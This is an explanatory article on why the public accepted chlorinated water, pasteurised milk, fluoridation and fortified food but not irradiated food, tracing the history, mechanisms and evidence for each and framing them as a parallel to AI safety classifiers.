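# Public acceptance of food irradiation, water fluoridation and other unseen safety processes, and what it suggests for AI safety filters

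## What are unseen safety processes, and how do they work?

Unseen safety processes are protective treatments or checks that someone applies to a product before it reaches people, and that those people cannot detect when they use it. For example, water utilities add chlorine to drinking water, dairies heat milk, many towns adjust the fluoride in their water supply, and some food companies expose spices, meat or fruit to radiation. Fluoridated water tastes like any other water, and an irradiated mango looks like any other mango. Chlorine is a borderline case because some people can taste it, though few could tell from the taste whether it had disinfected the water.

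The definition includes checks as well as treatments because AI companies now run similar checks. Many chatbots work alongside a safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks or flags those it rates as harmful. Most users notice it only when it blocks something.

Acceptance here means what people do when they can decide, such as buying irradiated food, voting for fluoridation or continuing to use a product. It doesn't include what they say in surveys, which can differ from what they do.

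### The usual bargain

Each process imposes a small burden on everyone. The burden may be financial, and the American Dental Association's *Fluoridation FAQs* put the cost of fluoridation at between 50 cents and $3 per person per year. It may also be a trace of something unwanted, such as the by-products that form when chlorine reacts with organic matter in water, or only unease. In return, some people avoid falling ill, though nobody ever learns which people they were.

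In his 1985 paper *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations*, the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose explained why health authorities keep choosing measures that cover everyone. A large number of people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. An authority that looks only for the people in most danger (Rose's "high-risk strategy") will therefore miss many cases, and it may do better to lower everyone's risk a little (the "population strategy"). The drawback, which Rose called the prevention paradox, is that a measure that greatly benefits a population "offers little to each participating individual", in the wording that *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* quotes.

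A safety process can benefit a population without any individual noticing. Suppose a treatment prevents one illness a year for every 1,000 people. In a city of a million, it prevents 1,000 illnesses a year, which a health department would call a success. But someone who lives there for fifty years has only about a one in twenty chance of being spared an illness, and won't know whether they were.

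*Combating Disease Mongering* describes drawbacks of this approach that Rose identified in his paper, including a "worrisome" balance of benefit and risk, because everyone is exposed to any side effects for a small chance of benefit. The approach also reduces motivation, and *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* adds that public support for such a measure may be weak as a result.

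A second difficulty is that successful prevention is hard to see, and this would be true even if the individual benefit were large. Simon Chapman, an Australian public health scholar, writes in *The paradox of prevention* that prevention "succeeds when nothing happens". He imagines a television series about it, modelled on hospital documentaries, that invites viewers back next week to see whether Betty's blood pressure is still down. Failures can be just as hard to see. The World Health Organization's *Guidelines for Drinking-water Quality* warn that low-level contamination may cause a significant amount of scattered illness that health surveillance never traces to the water.

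Rose's paradox fits some of the four processes better than others. One of WHO's worked examples starts from river water polluted by people and livestock, with 100 *Campylobacter* bacteria in each litre, each with roughly a 2 per cent chance of infecting the person who swallows it. Anyone who drank a litre of this untreated water a day could expect an infection within days. Treatment to WHO's target reduces the risk to one case of illness a year for every 4,600 drinkers. The individual therefore gains a lot from treatment of a dirty source, but has no experience of the untreated water to compare it with. Fluoridation fits the paradox better. In *About Community Water Fluoridation*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates that it saves an average of $32 per person a year on dental treatment.

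A safety process at a water treatment plant does not depend on households remembering to do anything. People could see the process if they did it at home, but WHO says that home water treatment works only if people do it correctly and consistently, and that the very high adherence it requires is difficult to sustain.

### How the four processes work

**Chlorination.** Chlorine dissolved in water forms hypochlorous acid, an oxidant that damages the outer layers and enzymes of microbes. The aim is to inactivate the organisms that cause disease. LibreTexts' *Disinfection* describes sterilisation, which kills every organism, as more expensive and unnecessary for safe drinking water. Chlorine's effect depends on the concentration of free chlorine multiplied by the time it has to act. Based on WHO's figures, chlorine at 0.5 milligrams per litre needs five to ten seconds to inactivate 99 per cent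 of bacteria, up to an hour for viruses, and as much as eight hours for the parasite *Giardia* under the least favourable conditions. It does not work against the hardy oocysts (egg-like capsules) of another parasite, *Cryptosporidium*, so plants that draw on exposed sources also need filtration or ultraviolet light. Utilities also leave some disinfectant in the water to protect it in the pipes. WHO recommends 0.2 to 0.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre at the point of delivery. Some utilities instead use chloramine, a longer-lasting compound of chlorine and ammonia, for this.

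Pasteurisation uses heat to unfold the proteins that microbes need to live. A dairy can hold milk at 63 °C for 30 minutes or, as most large plants do, at 72 °C for 15 seconds, and then cools it quickly. The two settings have about the same effect, because the higher temperature makes up for the shorter time. Regulators chose them to destroy *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever and one of the most heat-resistant non-spore-forming pathogens in milk. Some harmless bacteria survive, which is why pasteurised milk still goes sour and needs refrigeration. Ultra-high-temperature milk, heated to about 135 °C or more for a few seconds, keeps for months in a sealed carton.

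Water fluoridation helps prevent tooth decay and, unlike food irradiation, does not kill microbes. Almost all water contains some natural fluoride, but usually too little to prevent decay, so utilities add enough to reach a set level. In the United States that level is 0.7 milligrams per litre, which the CDC compares to three drops in a 55-gallon barrel. Where the natural level is too high, a utility may remove some. Acid from bacteria in the mouth dissolves minerals out of tooth enamel. Fluoride in saliva helps the enamel rebuild and makes it more resistant to acid. The American Dental Association says that fluoride swallowed in childhood also strengthens teeth before they come through the gums.

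Food irradiation passes food, often already packed, through a beam of gamma rays, X-rays or electrons. The radiation breaks chemical bonds, partly by striking molecules directly and partly by splitting water into short-lived reactive fragments. Bacteria and insects can no longer reproduce once their DNA has enough of these breaks. Dose is measured in kilograys (kGy), and one kilogray is 1,000 joules of energy absorbed per kilogram of food. Less than 0.2 kGy stops potatoes from sprouting, and up to 1 kGy controls insects in fruit and grain. Meat and poultry typically need between 1 and 7 kGy, and spices may receive up to 30 kGy. Even 7 kGy warms food by less than two degrees Celsius, so it doesn't cook raw meat.

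### Why irradiated food does not become radioactive

Food becomes radioactive if radioactive material gets into it, or if radiation alters the nuclei of its atoms. Irradiation plants keep radioactive material out of the food by sealing the source. Cobalt-60, the usual source of gamma rays, sits in steel tubes, and the food passes by without touching it. X-ray and electron machines contain no radioactive source.

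Whether irradiation makes food radioactive depends on the energy of each ray or particle. Knocking a neutron out of a nitrogen nucleus takes about 10.5 million electronvolts (MeV), and more for carbon or oxygen. The gamma rays from cobalt-60 carry about 1.2 and 1.3 MeV. For machines, *Construction and validation of a psychometric scale to measure awareness on consumption* gives maximum energies of 5 MeV for X-rays and 10 MeV for electrons. These energies are more than enough to break a chemical bond, which takes only a few electronvolts, but too low to alter the main nuclei in food. A longer exposure delivers more rays but does not raise the energy of each one. A few rare nuclei, such as the heavy form of hydrogen, have lower thresholds, but any radioactivity that results is tiny compared with what food contains naturally.

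### What a 99.999 per cent reduction leaves behind

Engineers describe the killing power of heat, chlorine and radiation in factors of ten. For irradiation, the basic measure is the D10 value, the dose that kills 90 per cent of a given microbe in a given food. *Non-thermal Technologies for Food Processing* reports values from gamma-irradiated chicken that correspond to 0.68 kGy for *Listeria*, 0.40 kGy for *E. coli* and 0.60 kGy for *Salmonella*.

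If a portion of chicken carries a million *Salmonella*, a radiation dose of 0.6 kGy leaves 100,000 alive. Each further 0.6 kGy kills 90 per cent of the survivors, so a total of 3 kGy leaves ten. This 99.999 per cent reduction is called a "five-log" reduction. The same reduction would take 2 kGy for *E. coli* and 3.4 kGy for *Listeria*.

The expected number of surviving bacteria never quite reaches zero. If the portion starts with only 1,000 *Salmonella*, an average of 0.01 survive, so about one portion in a hundred still carries a living cell. Survivors can also multiply, and ten bacteria need only 17 doublings to become a million again. At half an hour per doubling, that could happen overnight on a warm kitchen counter, so a treated product still needs refrigeration and cooking.

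WHO sets its targets for water the same way. In its example, water from a river with ten *Cryptosporidium* per litre needs a 5.89-log reduction, which leaves about one organism in 79,000 litres.

### Which bodies endorse them

Official bodies support all four processes, though their support ranges from legally requiring a process to only permitting it. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Basic Information about Drinking Water Disinfection* (2009) states that the agency and the CDC believe the benefits of chlorination outweigh the potential risks of its by-products. WHO treats disinfection as one of several barriers that a water supply needs. The CDC, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the American Academy of Pediatrics advise people to drink only pasteurised milk products.

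Nearly all public health, medical and dental organisations, including WHO and the US Public Health Service, support fluoridation, according to *Water Fluoridation*, a page from NIDCR, the US government's dental research institute. The CDC recommends fluoridation but does not mandate it. The EPA has opened an expedited review of fluoride's health risks, according to Water Online's *EPA Hits Key Milestone In Expedited Review Of Fluoride*.

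The international basis for food irradiation is a 1981 decision by a joint committee of WHO, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency. *The attitude of Polish consumers toward food irradiation* reports that the committee found food treated with doses below 10 kGy safe. In the US, the FDA approves irradiation food by food. *Evaluating Factors Explaining U.S. Consumers’ Behavioral Intentions toward Irradiated Ground Beef* lists beef, pork, poultry, eggs, shellfish, fresh produce and spices among the approved foods. Approval allows companies to irradiate these foods but does not require them to.

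### Who decides, who can opt out, and who is told

All four have expert backing, so that alone cannot explain why the public has treated them so differently. They differ in who decides (an engineer, a regulator, a shopper or a voter), whether there is an opt-out (a practical way for one person to avoid a process that others receive), and whether there is disclosure (someone telling people that the process took place). The table gives the usual position in the United States.

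| Process | Who decides | Can one person opt out? | Is it disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorination | Regulators require disinfection; utility engineers choose the method and dose | Hardly; a home filter can remove the chlorine, but only after it has worked | In utility reports, not at the tap |
| Pasteurisation | Regulators; shoppers only where raw milk is on sale | Yes, where state law allows raw milk, or by not buying milk | Usually, on the carton |
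| Fluoridation | State and local governments, often voters directly | Partly, with some bottled waters or a suitable filter, at one's own expense | By the water provider, not at the tap |
| Irradiation | Regulators permit it; companies choose whether to use it; shoppers choose whether to buy | Easily for labelled food, with difficulty in restaurants | On shop packaging, with a symbol called the Radura; not on restaurant meals |

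Engineers have some freedom in how they disinfect water, but within rules. Texas requires either chlorine or chloramine in the pipes, according to the City of Merkel's *Facts about Drinking Water Disinfection and the Free Chlorine Conversion Process* (2025). Other countries have similar rules. For example, the Government of Ontario's *Procedure for Disinfection of Drinking Water in Ontario* makes disinfection the minimum treatment even for municipal systems that draw on groundwater.

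People who avoid fluoridated tap water may still consume added fluoride. CDC's *Community Water Fluoridation Frequently Asked Questions* explains that water sold as distilled, de-ionised, demineralised or purified contains little or no fluoride unless the label lists it. Some filters also remove fluoride. But food and drink companies use fluoridated water too, and their products reach people who don't drink it from the tap. The CDC calls this the halo effect and counts it as a benefit, though someone who wants no added fluoride would disagree.

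Chlorine and fluoride are the most useful pair in the table to compare, because both reach people through the same pipe without a label. A household can avoid fluoride at least as easily as chlorinated water. The two differ most clearly in the first column, since residents often vote on fluoride but are seldom asked about disinfection, which the law requires.

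## How did chlorinated water, pasteurised milk and fortified food become ordinary?

Routine chlorination of city water in the United States began with a contract dispute. In 1904 Jersey City, New Jersey, a city of about 200,000 people, started taking untreated water from a new reservoir at Boonton. The contract required the private water company to supply "pure and wholesome" water, and the city sued because it thought the water fell short. According to *A Public Health Giant Step*, a centenary history of the episode, bacterial counts were high on only a few days a year, mostly during floods.

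In May 1908 the court said sewers and sewage works for the towns upstream could solve the problem. Their cost would come off the price the city was to pay for the waterworks, which gave the city a financial reason to want sewers and the company one to find something cheaper. The company's adviser, a physician named John Leal, also doubted that sewers would work, because he thought most of the bacteria washed in from soil, roads and manured fields. On his advice, the court gave the company 90 days to suggest its own method.

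Leal chose chloride of lime, a cheap bleaching powder. The engineer George Warren Fuller designed the equipment, and dosing began on 26 September 1908. According to *Chlorination of Water* (Race, 1918), the first dose was 1.4 parts per million of chlorine, and the operators had cut it to 0.2 by the following April. Treatment cost 14 cents per million gallons, or $5.60 a day for the whole city.

### Who decided, and what did the public know?

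A private company made the decision on the advice of one doctor, Leal, without prior approval from any council or electorate. A popular article, *How one man poisoned a city's water supply*, describes Leal as acting in almost complete secrecy, with no official permission and no notice to the public. He also had no time for a pilot study. The court had invited the company to propose something but had not approved chlorine when people began drinking it, so the article slightly overstates the lack of permission.

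The secret was out by May 1909, when a local newspaper reported the city's complaint that the "chemical treatment" had not proved satisfactory. That June, Leal and his colleagues went to Milwaukee to present their results to the American Water Works Association, and worried city commissioners followed them to try to prevent an endorsement. The most determined opponents on record were public officials, who stood to lose their sewers.

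The wider public did dislike the idea, though. The engineer and historian Michael McGuire says in a DrexelNow interview, *How Two Men Helped Rid the U.S. of Typhoid*, that fear of adding chemicals to water had kept disinfection off the agenda throughout the 1890s. Many scientists shared that fear. In 1894 Thomas Drown, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the idea of chemical disinfection "repellent". McGuire partly blames food manufacturers, who were lacing their products with cheap chemicals at the time, which gave people good reason to distrust anyone who put chemicals in what they ate or drank.

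The case ended on 9 May 1910, when a special master (a court-appointed official who heard the evidence) approved the plant. In a finding that Race reprints, he said the process destroyed dangerous germs, left "no deleterious substances in the water" and made it purer than the supplies of other cities. He relied on chemical evidence and bacterial counts, and did not require proof that fewer people were falling ill.

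Other cities followed quickly. McGuire says that by 1914 more than 21 million people, 53 per cent of those with a municipal supply, were receiving chlorinated water. Race counted more than 1,000 cities and towns in North America chlorinating their water by 1918. By 1941, 85 per cent of US treatment plants used chlorine.

People did complain about chlorinated water. Race, the city bacteriologist of Ottawa, lists claims that it caused colic, killed fish and birds, corroded pipes and drew too much tannin out of tea. He thought most complaints came from suggestion, because some arrived after a city had announced chlorination but before it had started. He tells of a mayor's party that visited a treatment plant and asked for river water without any chemical in it. An assistant gave them ordinary chlorinated tap water, which they drank with relish. But Race also thought many complaints were justified,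 and that engineers should spend less time arguing with customers and more time fixing the taste.

### How many deaths did clean water prevent?

The best evidence is that Jersey City's dramatic fall in typhoid came from a change of water source, although *A Public Health Giant Step* credits chlorination. Beach's *Water infrastructure and health in U.S. cities* compares Jersey City with neighbouring Newark, which also originally drank from the polluted Passaic River. Newark abandoned the river in 1892, and its typhoid deaths fell by 60 to 70 per cent. Jersey City's stayed high until it changed source in 1896, when they fell by about 70 per cent. Each city later had to return briefly to the Passaic, Jersey City in 1898 and Newark in 1899, and each time typhoid jumped only in that city.

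Beach finds little sign that typhoid fell further in Jersey City, relative to Newark, after chlorination began in 1908. The typhoid death rate had already dropped from 80 per 100,000 people in 1895 to 21 in 1906, which left less to prevent. The court case that persuaded other cities to chlorinate therefore came from a place where chlorine probably made little difference to health.

The national estimates have also shrunk. The most famous comes from *The role of public health improvements in health advances* (2005), in which the economists David Cutler and Grant Miller attributed 43 per cent of the fall in death rates in 13 large cities between 1900 and 1936 to filtration and chlorination. The economists Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees later rechecked the data and found transcription errors. In *Comment on “Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts”* (2020), Cutler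 and Miller accepted several of the corrections and lowered their figure to 38 per cent. Their estimate of the reduction in infant mortality fell much further, from roughly 35 per cent to about 12 per cent.

The two teams still disagree, largely over how many people lived in each city. Calculating a death rate requires a population figure, and the census provided one only every ten years. Cutler and Miller used the Census Bureau's published rates where they existed, while Anderson and his colleagues estimated populations by drawing a straight line between census counts. That choice alone cuts the estimated effect of filtration on total mortality by more than a third. Beach calculates that under the critics' preferred method, clean water would explain about 19 per cent of the decline.

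The 19 per cent figure is plausible even though typhoid caused only 2.4 per cent of deaths in the cities that reported to the census in 1900, because typhoid also weakened the people who survived it and dirty water spread other diseases. An insurer's study found that typhoid survivors' risk of dying was three times the normal level in the first year after recovery and twice the normal level in the second. Beach concludes that for every typhoid death a city prevented, it also prevented two to five deaths from other causes, which would make clean water responsible for between 20 and 40 per cent of the fall in mortality from 1900 to 1940.

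Those figures cover all the improvements to water, and chlorine's own share is much less certain. In NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, Anderson, Charles and Rees found that filtration reduced infant mortality by 11 to 12 per cent in 25 cities between 1900 and 1940, but they found no evidence that chlorination was effective overall. In a separate study, they found that chlorination reduced Black infant mortality by 9 per cent and had no visible effect on White infant mortality. One possible reason is that Black families were less able to afford to boil or disinfect their water at home, so they gained more when the city treated it.

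Beach has a good objection to reading this as evidence against chlorine. One measure usually accounted for most of the improvement in each city, but the measure differed between cities. A city that had already found a clean source gained little from chlorine, and averaging over such cities hides chlorine's effect in the places where it mattered. Chicago, for example, applied chlorine at its lake intakes and did not filter its water until 1947, yet by 1930 its typhoid deaths had fallen by more than 99 per cent. Chicago had also changed its sewers, so the whole fall can't be attributed to chlorine. Clean water as a whole saved a great many lives, but nobody has isolated how many of them chlorine saved.

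### Why did pasteurisation take longer?

Milk was at least as dirty as water. Around 1900 it reached city customers unrefrigerated and two or three days old. It was often sold from open vats, and shoppers dipped their fingers in to taste it. Some dealers added chalk to hide the discolouration. By 1927 federal investigators had documented more than 600 milk-borne disease outbreaks, most of them typhoid.

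In 1908, the year Jersey City began chlorinating its water, Chicago passed the first US law with any pasteurisation requirement. *Milk Pasteurization and Mortality* (Feigenbaum, Hoehn-Velasco and Wahlers, 2026) describes the law as mainly a requirement to test cows for tuberculosis. Farmers whose herds failed could pasteurise their milk while they dealt with the problem. Strict testing could have meant slaughtering up to a quarter of the cattle in Illinois, so the state banned Chicago's testing rule. The city tried again in 1912 with a grading system that required lower-grade milk to be pasteurised from 1914. Outbreaks of polio and of hoof-and-mouth disease in cattle pushed the city to complete the change, and nearly all of its milk was pasteurised by 1916.

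Opponents of pasteurisation had plenty of time to organise. Eustice and Bruhn (2013), in *Consumer Acceptance and Marketing of Irradiated Foods*, mention about 70 objections, including that people should not meddle with nature, that heating might form dangerous substances, that pasteurisation would raise the price of milk and that it was unnecessary. They write that none of these predictions came true, but both are advocates of food irradiation, and Eustice is affiliated with the Minnesota Beef Council.

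Some objections to pasteurisation had a factual basis. Feigenbaum and colleagues note that heating does reduce the vitamin C in milk, as critics said, and health officials recommended oranges to make up for it. Officials also worried that dairies would get careless if they could rely on heat to clean up dirty milk, and observers at the time found some evidence that this happened. Neither problem was a good reason to drink raw milk from a city dealer.

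The alternative to pasteurisation was "certified" milk, raw milk from farms that met strict hygiene rules and accepted regular inspection. In the 1920s parts of the dairy industry and some insurers promoted it as the better choice. It addressed the complaint about dirty farms without heating the milk. But early in the century it cost nearly twice as much as other milk, and in large cities in 1936 it still averaged 17.4 cents when high-grade pasteurised milk averaged 13.3. An infected milker with no symptoms could also contaminate the milk, even on a spotless farm.

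Many dairies resisted pasteurisation as late as the 1930s. Some disliked the cost of the equipment, and others feared that praising pasteurised milk would make their unpasteurised milk look bad. But large dealers had reasons to adopt it. Pasteurised milk kept longer, and in 1922 the process cost less than half a cent a gallon. In 1915 Boston had no formal ordinance requiring pasteurisation, yet more than 80 per cent of its milk was pasteurised. A national survey in 1936 found 135 cities where all the milk was pasteurised, 70 of them without a legal requirement.

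In 1936, cities of more than half a million people pasteurised over 97 per cent of their milk, while towns of one to two thousand pasteurised about a quarter. Eustice and Bruhn estimate that pasteurisation took nearly 70 years to gain full acceptance in the United States.

Feigenbaum and colleagues compared death rates before and after cities passed pasteurisation ordinances, using cities without ordinances as a control. Deaths from typhoid, scarlet fever and non-pulmonary tuberculosis, the diseases they classed as milkborne, fell by 16 per cent, or 800 to 1,200 lives a year. Typhoid deaths alone fell by about a third, nearly as much as other researchers have found for water filtration. Infant deaths changed little, though reformers had argued for the policy mainly to protect infants. They suggest this is because many parents were boiling babies' milk or buying safer milk before the ordinances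 passed.

Britain was slower than the big American cities to restrict raw milk. Milk from tuberculous cows was killing about 2,500 people a year there in the 1930s, by a common estimate, but farmers and believers in natural milk helped to defeat a plan for compulsory pasteurisation in 1938. A 1949 law let ministers name areas where shops could sell only heat-treated milk or raw milk from tuberculosis-tested herds, and ministers extended those areas over the following years. Scotland banned sales of raw drinking milk in 1983. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, farmers may still sell it directly to customers, with a health warning on the label.

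### Why is raw milk coming back?

Acceptance of pasteurisation has been less permanent than acceptance of chlorine. In January 2026, Feigenbaum and colleagues described continued resistance from raw milk advocates and growing public promotion of raw milk in the United States. The main arguments, that heating spoils the taste and destroys nutrients, are the same as a century ago.

In spring 2024, weekly US sales of raw cow's milk were 21 to 65 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to the market research firm NielsenIQ, even though bird flu had just appeared in dairy herds. Sales rose from a low base, as only about 4 per cent of adults in an earlier federal survey said they had drunk raw milk in the past year, and about 1 per cent said they drank it weekly.

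The law leaves room for raw milk sales to grow. Since 1987 the FDA has banned the sale of raw milk across state lines, but each state decides what farmers and shops may sell inside its borders. Most states allow some form of sale, and the rules have recently been loosening. Iowa legalised sales by farms in 2023, and West Virginia legalised raw milk sales in 2024. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. accused the FDA of suppressing raw milk in 2024 and became health secretary in 2025.

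Raw milk outbreaks today mostly involve *Campylobacter*, *Salmonella* and dangerous strains of *E. coli* rather than typhoid. The CDC counted 202 outbreaks linked to raw milk between 1998 and 2018, with 2,645 illnesses. *Salmonella* from one California dairy made 171 people ill in 2023 and 2024, and Florida linked 21 illnesses to one farm in 2025. These numbers are small for a country of more than 300 million people, but few people drink raw milk, so the risk to each drinker is much higher than the average across the population.

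Some people probably buy raw milk partly because they have forgotten how dangerous milk used to be, since hardly anyone alive remembers milkborne typhoid. Today's raw milk is also safer than the milk of 1900, because it comes from healthier herds and refrigerated trucks, and some buyers mistakenly conclude that it is as safe as pasteurised milk.

### Does fortification need to be compulsory?

Food fortification differs from chlorination and pasteurisation because it adds nutrients rather than killing germs. It is a useful comparison because governments have tried both compulsory and optional versions.

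Iodised salt was a major success even though buying it was optional. A lack of iodine causes goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland in the neck, and in pregnancy it can damage the child's brain. Goitre was common around the Great Lakes, where the soil contains little iodine. Salt companies began selling iodised salt alongside plain salt in Michigan in 1924, and nationally within months. Before then, surveys in Michigan had found goitre in more than a third of schoolchildren. By the early 1950s, only a few per cent had it. Campaigners wanted a federal mandate, but their bill failed in 1948, and iodised salt remains optional in the United States.

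Unusually, US rules put the warning on the untreated product. Plain table salt must carry the words "This salt does not supply iodide, a necessary nutrient." A shopper who knows nothing about iodine will probably take the iodised packet, and anyone who objects to it can buy plain salt for about the same price.

Manufacturers can also opt out, which weakens this arrangement. Household choice worked well when households did most of the salting, but most of the salt in the American diet now comes from processed and restaurant food, and food companies mostly use plain salt.

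Folic acid is a harder case for a voluntary scheme. Women who get too little of this vitamin early in pregnancy are more likely to have a baby with a neural tube defect, a serious condition of the brain or spine such as spina bifida. The neural tube closes about four weeks after conception, when many women do not yet know they are pregnant, so supplements started after a positive test often come too late. The British Nutrition Foundation's *Flour to be fortified with folic acid* (2024) cites a study of nearly half a million women in England, of whom only 31 per cent had taken folic acid before pregnancy. It also reports that 89 per cent of women of childbearing age have low folate levels that may raise the risk of a neural tube defect.

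The United States has required folic acid in enriched flour since 1998. In 2007 Australia and New Zealand agreed to require it in bread from September 2009. Australia went ahead, but in New Zealand the baking industry campaigned against the rule and opponents called it mass medication. A newly elected government postponed the rule shortly before it was due to start, then made fortification voluntary in 2012. A later government decided in 2021 to make it mandatory, and since August 2023 millers have had to add folic acid to non-organic wheat flour for bread.

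New Zealand also began requiring bakers to use iodised salt in most bread in September 2009, the month the folic acid rule was due to start. Both rules involved the same bakers, bread and public, so a general dislike of fortified bread cannot explain why the iodised salt rule survived and the folic acid rule failed. Iodised salt had been in New Zealand kitchens for decades, which may have made it seem less like a medicine.

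The United Kingdom took longer to require folic acid in flour, but the final stage has been quieter. According to the British Dietetic Association's *Folic acid fortification of flour*, the policy had been under discussion since the 1990s. The mandate takes full effect on 13 December 2026, after a 24-month transition. UK Flour Millers, the trade body, says white and brown flour must contain 0.25 milligrams of folic acid per 100 grams. Before any loss in baking, a woman would have to eat about 160 grams of that flour a day to match the 0.4 milligram daily supplement that doctors recommend, so the health service still tells women to take the tablets.

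Adding folic acid to flour is expected to reduce neural tube defects by around 20 per cent, according to the government's guidance page, *Folic acid*. The Northern Ireland Department of Health estimates that this is about 200 cases a year across the UK. British law already required calcium, iron, niacin and thiamin in the same flour, so folic acid joined an existing list. Much of the published criticism comes from people who want more fortification. The British Nutrition Foundation welcomed the policy but questioned whether the level was high enough and whether enough products were covered. A Scottish charity for people with spina bifida, quoted in Food Standards Scotland's *Bread and flour to be fortified with folic acid*, had campaigned for fortification for more than 30 years.

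Compulsory fortification can leave people a choice. The UK rule exempts wholemeal flour, and New Zealand's exempts organic flour. The important difference from a voluntary scheme is that a woman who does nothing gets some folic acid under the new British rule, which she usually didn't before.

### Which explanation of success holds up?

One common explanation is that people accept a protective process when they can see the epidemic it stops. This fits Lincoln, in England, where engineers began chlorinating the water during a severe typhoid epidemic in 1904 and 1905 and continued despite complaints about a "mawkish taste". It also fits the last stage of pasteurisation in Chicago. It fits folic acid fortification badly, because neural tube defects, which number about a thousand cases a year in the UK on the government's figures, don't occur in outbreaks. Jersey City isn't a good fit either,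 since its typhoid had been falling for more than a decade and the lawsuit concerned a few bad days a year.

Another explanation is that these measures succeeded where officials decided before any opposition could form. Jersey City fits this only in part. People there were drinking chlorinated water before they could object, but a company introduced it and officials opposed it. New Zealand gives the idea more support, because bakers used the two years between the agreement on folic acid and its starting date to oppose it. Pasteurisation clearly doesn't fit, since it became almost universal despite decades of organised opposition. British folic acid policy also survived about thirty years of open discussion.

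The third possible explanation is that people tolerate a process more easily if they can avoid it. Iodised salt supports this about as well as any single case could. But chlorination spread faster than any of the other processes and was almost impossible to avoid. The New Zealand plan of 2009 also collapsed even though it would have exempted organic bread.

A fourth explanation, that the measures suited the businesses that had to carry them out, fits these cases better than the other three. Chlorine offered the Jersey City water company a way to avoid paying for sewers. Pasteurisation gave large dairies milk that kept longer, and it gave Illinois farmers an alternative to slaughtering their cows. Salt companies gained a new product to advertise. British millers say they worked closely with the government on folic acid, whereas New Zealand's bakers fought it. The dairies that held out longest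 were often those for which the equipment was a large expense. This pattern comes from half a dozen cases examined in hindsight, so it deserves some suspicion, but it accounts for New Zealand, where neither an opt-out nor expert support was enough.

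## Why did irradiated food stay rare in the shops?

Food irradiation started with far more official support than chlorination or pasteurisation. From the 1950s the US Army paid for research because it wanted meat that would keep for long periods without refrigeration. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear programme, paid for work on lower doses to make fruit, vegetables and fish last longer. In 1959 an article in *Food Technology* forecast that irradiation could capture 10 per cent of the market for suitable foods by 1980 (Pszczola, *Covered Irradiation over the Years*).

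The forecast was badly wrong for meat. The FDA approved irradiated beef in 1997, but in about 2011 it made up less than 0.1 per cent of the US beef market, according to Food Safety News' *Is It Time to Accept Food Irradiation?* Yet companies were irradiating roughly a third of the spices Americans ate. Any explanation for the rarity of irradiated meat also has to account for how common irradiated spices were.

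### Did regulation hold it back?

In 1958 Congress required companies to prove that a new food additive was safe before they used it, and it counted any source of radiation as an additive. Supporters of irradiation have long called this a mistake, because irradiation is a process and not an ingredient. Pauli and Takeguchi (1986), who both worked at the FDA, disagree in *Irradiation of Foods* and show that Congress knew irradiation was a process. Congress treated radiation equipment like a filter membrane, which also counts as an additive because traces of it may pass into food.

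Irradiated food was illegal unless the FDA had issued a regulation permitting that use of irradiation. Jersey City's water company had been able to add chlorine first and defend it in court later, but an irradiation company had to produce its evidence in advance. Once the FDA approved a use, any company could take advantage of it, so a firm that paid for safety studies also helped its competitors. Pauli and Takeguchi thought this probably discouraged individual firms from spending much on the studies.

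The FDA first approved irradiation for wheat in 1963 and potatoes in 1964, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigned against irradiation. The FDA also approved the Army's canned bacon in 1963, but withdrew that approval five years later. It did not approve spices until 1983, followed by pork in 1985, fruit and vegetables in 1986, poultry in 1990 and red meat in 1997. Poultry and red meat also needed approval from the Department of Agriculture, which took about two more years each time.

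Later petitions moved even more slowly. *Food Irradiation* (2010), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found six petitions that had been waiting an average of about 8.5 years, although the law gives the FDA 180 days. The petitioners were the Department of Agriculture, two trade associations and two firms that sell irradiation services, with no individual food company among them.

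Part of the delay came from the discovery in 2001 that irradiation can form furan, a possible carcinogen. By 2003 FDA officials had decided that furan was not a concern in meat and poultry. But the agency left two petitions for those foods pending because it had linked them to a third petition about mixed foods. Officials admitted to the GAO that this was an oversight. The FDA granted the two petitions in 2012, and in 2014 it approved irradiation of crabs, shrimp and other crustaceans, 13 years after the seafood industry had asked for it.

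The delays hindered some uses. Makers of ready-to-eat meats such as hot dogs could not irradiate them while they waited for approval. In 2008 the FDA approved irradiation of iceberg lettuce and spinach, but Eustice and Bruhn reported that nobody had used the approval. They suggested that this was because bagged salads often include carrots or cabbage, which were not approved at the dose needed to kill bacteria. But slow approvals cannot explain the shortage of irradiated chicken or ground beef, because companies have been free to sell irradiated chicken since 1992 and irradiated ground beef since 2000.

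### How did Food & Water, Inc. keep companies away?

The first US plant to specialise in irradiating food opened in Mulberry, Florida, in 1991. About 40 other gamma plants already existed, according to Morrison's *Food Irradiation Still Faces Hurdles*, but they mostly sterilised medical supplies and other industrial goods. Vindicator, Inc. owned the new $7 million plant. Sam Whitney, who ran the company, planned to treat fruit and vegetables but expected most of his business to come from chicken.

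A small campaign group called Food & Water, Inc. set out to stop him. Walter Burnstein, a New Jersey physician, headed the group, and Michael Colby was its director. Food & Water Watch, founded in 2005, is a separate organisation that also opposes irradiation. Its director, Hauter (2008), argued in *FDA Approves Irradiation Despite Uncertainties About Consumer Safety* that the FDA should have concentrated on preventing contamination of spinach.

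Food & Water, Inc. began with alarming claims about health. The Los Angeles Times' *Irradiated Fruit Due in Florida Stores Later This Year* (1991) reports that the group ran a $300,000 publicity campaign. Its radio advertisement suggested that irradiated fruit and vegetables might kill people, and raised the possibility of cancer, genetic damage and birth defects. The group also said that irradiation destroyed nutrients, created harmful new chemicals and exposed food to the equivalent of 30 million chest X-rays.

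The X-ray figure is roughly right for the dose the chicken absorbs, but a person who eats the chicken absorbs none of it. The maximum dose for poultry was 3 kGy, and a chest X-ray delivers about a ten-thousandth of a gray.

The group then threatened to start a worldwide boycott of all Florida produce, irradiated or not, as soon as irradiated fruit went on sale. This gave people outside the irradiation business a reason to oppose the plant, since an orange grower could now lose money because a strawberry grower had used irradiation.

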